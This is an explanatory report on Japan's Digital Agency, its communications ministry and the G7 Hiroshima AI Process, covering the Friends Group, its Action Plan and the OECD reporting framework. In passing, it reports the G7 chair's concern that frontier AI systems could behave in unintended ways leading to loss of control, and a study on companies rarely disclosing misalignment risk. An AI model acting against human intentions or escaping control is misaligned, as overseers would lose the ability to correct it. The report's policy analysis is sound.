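# Japan's Digital Agency in the Hiroshima AI Process and international AI cooperation

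## What the Hiroshima AI Process is and which Japanese ministry does what

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the G7 countries and the EU to agree common rules for advanced AI. It began in 2023, when Japan held the G7 presidency, and is named after the city that hosted that year's summit. It produced guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It also led to the Friends Group, in which supporting governments meet, and a questionnaire run by the OECD, through which developers publish how they apply the Code.

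The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (the communications ministry) leads the Japanese government's work on the Hiroshima AI Process. The Digital Agency has a much smaller part. Japan founded the agency in September 2021 to digitalise public administration. Its international work grew from that task and covers digital government, digital identity, data flows and, increasingly, the use of AI by civil servants. Both bodies send people to the same G7 meetings, so it is easy to credit one with the other's work.

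### What the G7 agreed in 2023

Japan had brought AI to the G7 once before. At a 2016 meeting of information and communications ministers in Takamatsu, its communications minister proposed international talks on the social and economic effects of AI and on principles for developing it. In a speech on the website of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, that minister recalled that guidelines for AI research and development followed.

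On 29 and 30 April 2023, the G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki and agreed to hold talks on generative AI as soon as possible. Three weeks later, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to launch the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body of governments and experts. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* lists the subjects the leaders named, including governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

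The ministers next met online for one hour on 7 September. They backed four pieces of work: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, principles for all AI actors, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects such as research into identifying AI-generated disinformation (G7, 2023). On 30 October the G7 leaders asked for a complete policy framework by the end of the year (G7, 2023). The ministers endorsed it on 1 December and described it as the first international framework of its kind (G7, 2023). They encouraged all AI actors to follow the principles "as appropriate" and called on developers of advanced systems to commit to the Code, though no company has a legal duty to do either.

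### Who does what in Tokyo

The communications ministry supplies the people who run the process. Teramura Yukio, then the ministry's assistant vice-minister for international affairs, and Iida Yoichi, then special policy adviser to its minister, presented the process in July 2025 (Teramura and Iida, 2025, *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework*). Iida also chaired the Friends Group and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee, the two bodies where most of the follow-up happens.

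The ministry may lead partly because it has AI expertise that most other ministries lack. The Washington think tank CSIS (2025) blamed the repeated rewriting of Japan's AI strategy on a shortage of specialists. It said only the communications and economy ministries had any expertise in AI technologies, and even theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which drafts strategy for the whole government, borrowed staff from those two.

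The foreign ministry handles diplomacy for the process. In March 2025, for example, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Geneva exchanged documents with the World Economic Forum on a project to get the Code adopted outside the G7, according to the mission's *Exchange of Documents with the World Economic Forum (WEF)* (2025). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) covers industry. At the G7 meeting in Montreal in December 2025, its state minister spoke about supply chains and the commercial use of quantum technology, and METI's international office handled the G7's plan for AI adoption by small firms. These roles overlap, though. State ministers from METI, the communications ministry and the Digital Agency all went to Montreal, where they jointly met a British minister to discuss AI policy, according to METI's *State Minister Ino Participates in the G7* (2025).

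The Digital Agency handles digital government and Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Japan's policy of letting data cross borders freely while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. Prime Minister Abe proposed DFFT at Davos in 2019, and the G20 endorsed it in Osaka the same year. The agency has taken part in the G7 since 2022. Its *International Relations* page lists that work alongside the G20, digital partnerships with other governments and memoranda of cooperation on digital government, but has no separate entry for the Hiroshima AI Process.

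### What the agency did at Takasaki

The agency hosted the Takasaki meeting jointly with the communications ministry and METI. The three ministers, Matsumoto Takeaki (communications), Kono Taro (digital affairs) and Nishimura Yasutoshi (economy), chaired it together. Cross-border data was the first of the six topics on the agenda, and responsible AI was the fifth.

Each body then published its own account, with a different emphasis. The Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) presents DFFT as the main result. The ministers had agreed, for the first time, to set up an international framework with a permanent secretariat to put DFFT into practice. This framework, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, was later based at the OECD. Kono held seven bilateral meetings around the conference and raised data flows in every one. He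 also exchanged views on generative AI in his meetings with Canada, Italy and the United States. At the closing press conference, he again singled out DFFT, calling it a key policy of the Kishida government.

METI's *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023) centres its outline of the discussions on Nishimura's proposals on emerging technologies. Matsumoto is the relevant figure for AI governance. The Cabinet Office attached Matsumoto's comment from the chairs' press conference to its summary of the AI results, *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*. Matsumoto said that the G7 should speed up its discussions and send a strong message about where it was heading.

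The Digital Agency can claim a part in the decision that led to the Hiroshima AI Process, because its minister, Kono, co-chaired the meeting where it was made. The official accounts do not credit him with any particular proposal on AI governance. Matsumoto chaired the process's own ministerial meeting in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023).

This might have changed after the G7 ministers met in Italy in March 2024, when Japan Up Close (2024) wrote that Kono was pushing for AI in government and was "seeking to foster this framework through Japan's Digital Agency". At their next meeting, in Como that October, the ministers welcomed four documents. The Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) says the agency led the work on three of them: a toolkit on AI in the public sector, a compendium of digital government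 services and a comparison of the members' approaches to digital identity. The agency did not claim to have led the fourth, the framework for monitoring the Code of Conduct. Its AI work for the G7 was substantial but concerned governments as users of AI, while responsibility for the rules for developers stayed outside the agency.

### Two meetings in 2026

The Paris meeting of 29 May 2026 followed the same pattern. France held the presidency and set four themes: secure AI, AI adoption for growth, the resilience and resource use of the digital sector, and the online safety of minors.

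Horiuchi Noriko, state minister (the political rank just below minister) at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, spoke for the Hiroshima AI Process. Horiuchi wanted the Friends Group to include more developing countries and the revision of the reporting framework to draw in smaller companies. In their declaration, the G7 ministers commended the revision, welcomed the group's expansion and recognised the process as an important platform for governments, companies and civil society, according to the ministry's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

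The Digital Agency sent Tomiyasu, its vice-minister for digital policy, who presented the agency's guideline on how Japanese government bodies should buy and use generative AI and offered it as a model for other countries. Tomiyasu also argued that DFFT underpins all four of the French themes, because safe and secure AI depends on access to diverse data. This is the agency's most direct link between its own policy and AI safety, but the Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026) records it only as a general claim, with no proposal. The G7 declaration reaffirms the commitment to DFFT in a passage on data that comes before the four themes.

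The two Japanese releases overlap so little that they could describe separate meetings. The agency's release does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, and the ministry's does not mention Tomiyasu, the guideline or DFFT. The two officials also held separate bilateral talks. Tomiyasu met representatives of Canada and France, while Horiuchi met ministers from France, Germany, Italy and Britain, as well as the OECD's deputy secretary-general.

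On 20 October the G7 ministers met again, online, to follow up on Paris and on the June summit in Evian. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, was now the first item. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), by the editor of the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, sets out the French chair's statement from the communications ministry's provisional translation. The chair described two groups of risks. The systems themselves could have cybersecurity problems or behave in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of control. Malicious users could use the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before release, and the chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

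The chair pointed to existing mechanisms, including international standards bodies, the OECD's working party on AI governance, an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and the Hiroshima reporting framework. The chair also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to connect the G7's existing channels, including those of cybersecurity agencies, finance ministries and central banks, and foreign ministries. The ministers did not decide to create the group. If they do, Japan will need to decide which ministry will represent it, and the communications ministry could not cover all those fields alone.

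Communications Minister Fujii Hisayuki spoke for Japan. He said the Hiroshima AI Process, as a common basis for AI governance, had to respond quickly to new risks. He offered three contributions: cooperating with the G7 and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing, using the Friends Group to spread the G7's values, and working with like-minded and developing countries on trustworthy AI.

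It is less clear whether the Digital Agency also attended. 春夏冬 names Fujii as Japan's participant and nobody from the agency. But that report relies on the communications ministry's material, and the ministry also left Tomiyasu out of its account of Paris. Jiji Press' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* (2026) likewise names Horiuchi as Japan's representative in Paris and does not mention the agency. An agency official may well have been on the October call, but there is no public record of one speaking.

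### The cabinet change of October 2026

By then the minister in charge of the Digital Agency was also, for the first time, in charge of national AI policy. Furukawa Toshiharu is listed in the cabinet of 15 October as digital minister, minister of state for AI strategy, and minister for promoting AI and digital reform. As recently as March, a separate minister had held the AI strategy portfolio.

On 20 October, the day of the online G7 meeting, the cabinet created the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council and made the Digital Agency its secretariat, with help from the Cabinet Secretariat and the Cabinet Office. The council replaced an earlier one on digital, administrative and fiscal reform that had met 14 times since 2023. 春夏冬 (2026), in *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置 デジタル行財政改革会議は廃止し検討引き継ぎ*, matched the new council's 13 ministerial seats to the cabinet list and found that eight people fill them.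 Furukawa holds three seats, including co-chair alongside Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara Minoru. Fujii holds two, both as an ordinary member.

The secretariat supports the council, and the chairs direct it. Furukawa gains more from the tasks that Kihara assigned at the first meeting, on 22 October. According to 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026), the record of the prime minister's office, Furukawa is to describe by the end of the year what government, industry and daily life should look like in 2030 once AI has transformed them, and to write principles for the reforms needed to get there. Furukawa is also to review the AI Act and related laws and to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, the government's AI safety centre.

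The new arrangement is domestic. The cabinet gave the council three subjects: regulation, AI and digital infrastructure, and the use of AI across society. Kihara did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in the published remarks. The arrangement's most likely route to international influence is the AI Safety Institute, because the institute belongs to the evaluation network that the G7 chair had listed two days earlier.

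There is no sign that the lead on the process itself has moved. Furukawa was already in office when Fujii spoke for the process on 20 October. The communications ministry kept announcing new members of the Partners' Community, the companies and organisations that support the Friends Group, on 8 and 19 October. On 5 November it held its regular policy talks with France in Tokyo, with AI security on the agenda, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). The question of who leads could still come up in the new year, because Kihara postponed the council's work on "strengthening AI governance" until then.

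## How the Friends Group works and what the Digital Agency does in it

Japan uses the Friends Group to take the Hiroshima AI Process to governments outside the G7. Japan's communications ministry runs the group with help from the foreign ministry, the OECD and the World Bank. The Digital Agency's only visible contribution is a video message from its minister to the group's first meeting in Tokyo, in February 2025.

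### How governments join and what they get

Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced the group in May 2024, at an event alongside the OECD's ministerial meeting. He said the members would work with Japan to implement the guiding principles and the Code of Conduct, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. But to join, a government only has to support the "spirit" of the process. The communications ministry's *News & Updates* (2025) lists new members by date but gives no criteria or procedure for joining. The date a country joined can also be unclear. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) says the country joined in May 2024, but the Japanese ministry announced it that September.

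Members of the Friends Group take on no legal duties. Harayama Yuko, who heads the Tokyo centre of the Global Partnership on AI's expert community, told the first meeting that this sets the group apart from many other international frameworks, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025).

In return, members get meetings, contact with AI companies, shared information and some training. The communications ministry's March 2025 slides describe the first meeting as a chance to train officials from developing countries in AI policy. The ministry, in turn, wanted members to encourage their own AI developers to use the reporting framework.

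Membership has grown steadily, as has the Partners' Community:

| Date | Governments (including the EU) | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 49 | not yet launched |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |

Unconfirmed figures put the group at 70 in August 2026 and the community at 52 in October.

Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined the Friends Group in 2024, after its launch. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt had joined by October 2025, according to the communications ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Peru, Switzerland and the Philippines were not yet members then but attended the March 2026 meeting, presumably as members, since Brazil was the only observer. The EU and Japan have promised to encourage more countries to join.

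### What the Partners' Community adds

The communications ministry launched the Partners' Community at the first Tokyo meeting. Partners attend Friends Group meetings, give member governments information about the process and encourage AI developers to use the reporting framework. They pay nothing and have no obligations.

Seven of the 16 founding partners were Japanese companies, including NTT, NEC and SoftBank, and five were American: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The others were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's aid agency JICA and SaferAI, a European nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Ten more partners had joined by October 2025, including Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum and the UN Development Programme (UNDP).

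The community lets small governments meet the companies whose systems they may want to regulate or buy. It also gives those companies a large role in the group's work, as the 2026 Action Plan shows.

### The two Tokyo meetings

The communications ministry hosted the first meeting on 27 and 28 February 2025, and its negotiator, Iida Yoichi, chaired it. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials. Prime Minister Ishiba Shigeru opened the meeting by video, and Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, gave the keynote speech. Participants visited NEC and the state research institute NICT on the first day. On the second day, governments presented their AI policies, according to the communications ministry's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025). Apart from the new Partners' Community, the meeting mainly produced a shared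 statement of support for more international cooperation.

The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted the second, more ambitious meeting on 15 and 16 March 2026. State Minister Horiuchi Noriko read a message from Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae, who promised that Japan would help countries develop AI suited to their own languages and cultures (Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*). Communications Minister Hayashi Yoshimasa also spoke, and the ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches. On the second day, participants split into four rooms for about three hours to discuss AI governance and the use of AI in society.

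The OECD announced a pilot for revising the reporting framework, the World Bank announced an AI Academy for developing countries, and the group published an action plan for the coming year.

Government attendance fell as membership grew. About 40 of the 55 members went to the first meeting, but only 34 of 66 went to the second, compared with 32 of the 38 partners. Nine countries took part at ministerial level, and Japan was the only G7 country among them, according to the communications ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The group seems to matter more to Southeast Asian governments, four of which took part at that level, than to the other G7 members whose rules it promotes.

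### The Action Plan 2026

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided its plan into two parts, on AI governance and on the use of AI in society. Every action is voluntary. The lead bodies are as follows:

| Action | Lead bodies |
|---|---|
| Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the reporting framework | OECD, communications ministry, Thailand's foreign ministry |
| Seminars and roundtables on AI governance | Communications ministry, Egypt's communications ministry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NTT, Rakuten, SaferAI, ISACA, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the Asian Productivity Organization (APO) |
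| Information on AI governance, shared on websites | Anthropic, Autodesk, APO, CAIDP, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, Salesforce, UNDP |
| Studies of how the process fits with other governance frameworks | Communications ministry, IMDA, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Examples and good practice in using AI | Communications ministry, Anthropic, Autodesk, Business Software Alliance, CAIDP, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce, UNDP, the Global Partnership on AI's expert centres |
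| AI Academy courses in Japan for Friends Group members | World Bank, communications ministry |
| Programmes for young AI talent | APO, JICA, Microsoft, the Global Partnership on AI's expert centres |

Only four of the 66 governments lead anything: Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore. Companies and other organisations supply most of the rest.

An annex describes the individual pledges, which vary a lot. Some are new and specific. SaferAI promised a workshop in the first half of 2026 on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, and Adobe promised a seminar later that year on labelling the origin of digital content. Singapore offered a workshop on making the performance and safety of chatbots more transparent. Fayston, a school in South Korea, planned a working paper comparing the reporting framework with the way schools are governed and accredited.

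Other pledges describe what the partner was already doing. Anthropic listed its existing transparency website and safety policy, KDDI listed an AI security portal that was already online, and Autodesk listed its published AI research. The pledges may help governments find this material, but the companies would probably have published it without a plan.

The communications ministry probably collected most of the plan's pledges before the two days of discussion, although it presents the plan as a result of them. Its one-page overview, *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要* (2026), lists the actions and lead bodies but describes the plan as still to be announced.

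### What has been carried out since

The clearest result was the promised workshop in Bangkok two weeks later, on 30 and 31 March. Thailand's foreign ministry and the OECD held it with support from the Japanese and British foreign ministries. Officials from Southeast Asia tried out the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which is meant to help governments write AI policy. It consists of a self-assessment tool, an AI assistant that searches policies from around the world, and fact sheets. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft described their own experience, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

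The organisers also wanted users to check the toolkit's main features before its release, planned for 2 June (OECD (2026)). The OECD has since released it. Ministers had started the project at the OECD's 2025 council meeting (OECD (2026)), and Bangkok had hosted a first workshop that August. The work was therefore already well advanced when the Action Plan gave the Friends Group a part in it.

Judging by the public record, the AI Academy has moved more slowly. In slides from May 2026, the World Bank (2026) still listed it as something to deliver. The communications ministry and the bank already have experience of this kind of training. They signed a memorandum of cooperation in April 2023 and held a five-day Digital Academy in December 2024, according to the ministry's *Results of the Digital Academy in Collaboration with the World Bank* (2024). The new academy is to cover skills, infrastructure,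 AI in several languages and "small AI", the bank's term for solutions for particular sectors and places.

Two partners have also followed up on their pledges. CAIDP, a US-based civil society group, has published the resource page it promised, *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). The APO, an intergovernmental body in Tokyo, pledged podcasts, panel discussions and a summit. In April, Teramura Yukio of the communications ministry visited the APO's offices to discuss this work and recorded a podcast episode, though the project's website was still under development (APO, 2026).

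Progress on comparing governance frameworks is harder to judge. Singapore and Japan are to map the Code of Conduct onto ASEAN's generative AI guide. A Japan–ASEAN text on the communications ministry's website lists the mapping under "ongoing collaboration", so the two sides had agreed on the work, but the text gives no result. It is also unclear whether SaferAI's workshop, Adobe's seminar and the APO's summit went ahead. The plan runs until March 2027 and has no procedure for checking whether participants have kept their pledges.

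### Where the Digital Agency appears

Taira Masaaki, then digital minister, sent the video message for the end of the 2025 meeting. The communications ministry summarises it together with the closing remarks of Ikuina Akiko, parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, saying that both thanked the participants and hoped for further exchange. The summary mentions no proposal from Taira and no offer of work by the agency.

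The published outcome for 2026 lists five Japanese politicians as participants: three from the communications ministry, Onoda Kimi, who was minister of state for AI strategy, and Shimada Tomoaki from the foreign ministry. The digital minister is not among them. The full Action Plan, including its annex, does not mention the Digital Agency.

The agency is also absent from the work around the meeting. The foreign ministry brought AI policy officials from seven countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam, to Japan from 14 to 20 March. After the Friends Group meeting, they visited startups and research centres and met staff from METI and the AI Safety Institute, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). The Digital Agency was not among the stops. The only people from Japan whom the foreign ministry named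 at the Bangkok workshop were its own official and Teramura, neither of them from the agency.

The communications ministry is the only Japanese government body that leads the action on sharing examples of AI use. This is where the Digital Agency's lack of a leading role is most surprising. The agency provides GENAI, a generative AI service for Japanese government staff, and two months later it offered its guideline on generative AI to the G7 as a model. Many Friends Group members could use that experience.

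Such lists name politicians, speakers and lead bodies, so the agency could have done work that they don't show. An agency official may have been among the 190 participants in 2026, commented on a draft or passed examples to the communications ministry. There is no public evidence of this, but officials seldom leave any when they help another ministry.

Onoda spoke at the 2026 reception as AI strategy minister. Furukawa now holds both that post and the digital one, so a digital minister may well appear at the next meeting. If Furukawa speaks there, it will not necessarily mean that the agency has taken on work for the group.

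### What a group without duties can change

Some observers doubt that the process changes much. When Kishida launched the group, David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the process a rather incremental attempt at global regulation (GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*). In June 2025 CAIDP, by then a partner, welcomed the process but told the G7 that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and asked for enforceable law.

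The Action Plan partly supports them. A government can join without attending meetings or leading any work, and about half the members did not attend in 2026. Membership also does not require a government to make its companies follow the Code.

The Japanese government says the group spreads the rules beyond the G7. In *AI Diplomacy*, the foreign ministry says that use of the principles and the Code is expanding to developing countries. Membership has moved in that direction. Eight of the nine countries that joined between the launch and October 2025 belonged to neither the OECD nor the EU, compared with seven of the first 49 members. Even so, about three quarters of the members that October were OECD or EU countries, or the EU itself, so most members already had other places to discuss AI policy with the G7.

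The case for the group is therefore strongest in Southeast Asia. Officials there have received training, tested the OECD's toolkit and met the companies that build the models. Cambodia's minister also used the 2026 meeting to talk with Hayashi about a memorandum the two countries signed that January. This is useful, but it shows only that governments are taking part, not yet that any has changed its policy because of the process. Some of it might have happened anyway, since the communications ministry and the World Bank had agreed to cooperate on training a year before the Friends Group existed.

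Another gap, which more training will not fill, is China's absence from the group's October 2025 membership list. In June 2026 Taira, by then a former digital minister, argued that global AI rules must include China, according to Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026). China co-sponsored two UN resolutions on AI in 2024, backed by 123 and 145 countries. Those resolutions are not binding either, but the UN is a more likely place than the Friends Group to bring China in.

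## How the OECD reporting framework works and what it has produced

The reporting framework is the part of the Hiroshima AI Process that deals directly with companies. The OECD publishes their answers to its questionnaire without checking them. By 19 November 2026, 44 organisations had published 60 reports, according to the OECD's list. The reports show what companies say they do about AI risks, but are much less useful for judging how well those measures work.

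The communications ministry promotes the framework in Japan. The Digital Agency has no visible part in it.

### From the G7's request to the launch

In March 2024 the G7 ministers, meeting in Italy, promised to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the Code. Their working group on digital and technology policy passed the job to the OECD. Experts from business, universities and civil society contributed to a draft questionnaire, which the OECD tested from 9 July to 6 September with 20 organisations from ten countries, including Japan. The testers included global technology companies, start-ups and firms that audit AI systems, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The G7 agreed on the questionnaire at the end of the year.

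The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025, asked for the first reports by 15 April and invited organisations to update them every year. According to the OECD, thirteen companies, seven of them Japanese, had already pledged to take part. Twelve had published a report by 23 April, and Amazon followed in October.

### The eleven actions and the questions about them

The Code's eleven actions for developers of advanced AI are, in brief:

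1. Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release.
2. After release, find and fix vulnerabilities and, where necessary, deal with incidents and misuse.
3. Publish what the systems can and cannot do, and what they should and should not be used for.
4. Share information and report incidents to other organisations, including governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
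6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Where technically possible, help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks.
8. Give priority to research and investment that reduce risks to society, safety and security.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with global problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
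11. Control the data that goes into the systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The communications ministry's guide for new participants, published in June 2026, matches the sections to the actions:

| Section | Actions covered |
|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
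| 3. Transparency reports on advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| 4. Governance, incident management and transparency | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Identifying AI-generated content and its origin | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety | 1, 8 |
| 7. Benefits for people and the world | 9 |

### From submission to publication

Organisations submit their Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports through the OECD's website. Under the first version of the framework, they had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that this excluded organisations from 13 Friends Group countries, including Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and Viet Nam. Many companies in the region where the Friends Group is most active therefore could not report.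 No organisation from the 13 countries had published a report by November 2026.

The OECD publishes every submission in full under the submitting organisation's name. It does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" the content before publication, and the submitting organisation remains responsible for its accuracy. Participants can receive recognition under a Hiroshima AI Process brand, but the OECD warns that this recognition neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they comply with the Code.

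Action 1, for example, concerns identifying and reducing risks. The first version covered how organisations identify and evaluate risks throughout the life of an AI system. The second also covers AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with little human involvement. One very small company replied that it assesses which tools and connections each AI tool can reach, and "what it could do without human action". The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes this answer without naming the company.

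According to the quoted answer, the company looks beyond the AI model to the other systems the model can affect. This is sensible, and a customer could ask to see the assessments. But the company doesn't say there how much independence it considers too much, or whether it has ever rejected a tool, and the OECD hasn't checked that the assessments take place.

Other answers contain even less. When asked in the first version whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks, many organisations simply answered yes, according to the ministry's guide. Length also limited the detail. According to Bogen and colleagues, NTT's 2025 report answered all 39 questions in 12 pages, less than a third of a page for each.

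### What the first round showed

The OECD had published 19 reports by late April 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. Nine of the 25 came from Japan, the most of any country, and seven came from the United States. Of the first 24 participants, 18 were large organizations with at least 250 employees.

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. It compares what the organisations wrote on each of the seven subjects. The OECD has since described the analysis as covering all 25 reports, but five of them came out after it was published.

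The OECD found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, which means trying to make a system fail, and using AI to test other AI. Larger technology firms tended to be more advanced, especially in assessing risks to society. Few organisations apart from some large firms used tools such as watermarks to show where content came from, according to the OECD's announcement, republished by Zawya as *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

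The communications ministry's guide, which draws on the same reports and partly on the OECD's analysis, adds that many organisations set thresholds for different levels of risk. Many also combine measurements, such as bias scores and false-positive rates, with expert judgement. Organisations commonly use outside experts, though some use none. A few release new systems to gradually larger groups.

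The reports are good evidence of which methods are in use, and another company could copy those methods. Because the 20 organisations volunteered and described their own practices, the reports are only weak evidence of how common the methods are in the industry. The OECD's announcement also refers to "many" organisations without giving a number. A single round of reporting cannot show whether the framework improved anything.

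### What version 2.0 changed

The first version suited large developers best. Small firms often lacked the staff and policy knowledge to answer it, and firms that only use or adapt other companies' models found many questions irrelevant. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, yet its report still ran to 43 pages, the second longest of the first 24. The Code can also be hard for small firms to apply. A Canadian government toolkit for small firms that use AI singled out actions 1, 2 and 10 as particularly difficult.

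The OECD piloted a revised version of the framework in March 2026 and launched it on 28 May. It kept the seven sections but changed some questions. Several now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so small firms have less to write and readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. The OECD also added questions about AI agents and explicitly opened the framework to organisations that deploy or provide AI without developing it, according to its *Inside AI risk management* (2026). Some deployers had already reported under the first version.

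On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports under the new version. Seven came from Japanese companies: Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten and Ubie. 春夏冬 reported that the communications ministry gave the same totals. Four more reports followed in November, one of them from Japan.

Of the 31 participants on the OECD's list, 16 had taken part in the first round and 15 were new. France, which had no reports in the first round, now had nine, including one from RATP, the Paris transport operator. France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris probably contributed. Japan was no longer the largest participant. SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA did not return, and Ubie was the only newcomer in October. In late 2025, a University of Tokyo report on a training event described Japan as leading the world in this kind of disclosure, which is harder to argue now.

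The new format has already made the results more precise. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those report specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the data and tools an agent can reach (OECD). The first analysis contained little detail of this kind. The OECD plans a fuller analysis based on reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

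### Criticism and replies

The most thorough independent study is by Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two research organisations in Washington. They read the first 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework or might use it. They are broadly sympathetic to the framework. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out.

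The main complaint about the reports is that the answers were too general. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often left it unclear whether a practice was already in place or only planned. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which companies can change or delete. The large developers had the most resources for writing reports, but sometimes gave less detail than small firms trying to build a reputation.

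Many participants told researchers that getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities while preparing a report was as useful as publishing it, according to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*. That is a good reason for a company to take part, but it does little for a customer or regulator who has only the published text.

The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on a particular model, and ten mixed the two. The OECD designed version 2.0 to address this, following the study's advice to combine structured and open questions. The new version should make it easier to see which organisations report which practices, though a ticked box doesn't show how well a practice is carried out. Ranking or scoring the reports would be difficult, because participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected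 to a proposal to do so. Comparison would benefit companies with good practices more than those with weak ones, which have strong reason to resist it.

A more basic objection is that companies are reporting on themselves. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". It examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that companies often leave out important risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% that of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human intentions. The study recommends that companies state which risks they face and which measures address each one. Its sample excludes several leading developers that were not publicly listed, and it did not assess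 the Hiroshima reports in particular. Even so, the results are a strong argument against letting companies choose which risks to discuss.

The OECD defends the voluntary approach. Its director for science, technology and innovation, Jerry Sheehan, said that such reporting "can help disseminate best practices, reduce regulatory fragmentation" and encourage smaller firms to adopt AI. This may well be true, but it does not answer the concern about verification. As a modest remedy, Bogen and colleagues proposed that companies state which parts of their reports an outside auditor has checked and what the auditor found.

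The history of climate reporting supports both sides. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first reported on climate risks in inconsistent ways, until recommendations published in 2017 gave them a common format that regulators later built into mandatory standards. The Hiroshima framework could provide a basis for AI rules in the same way. But the clearest change in behaviour they cite came when Britain made emissions reporting mandatory for listed companies, whose emissions then fell by about 8% relative to similar European firms.

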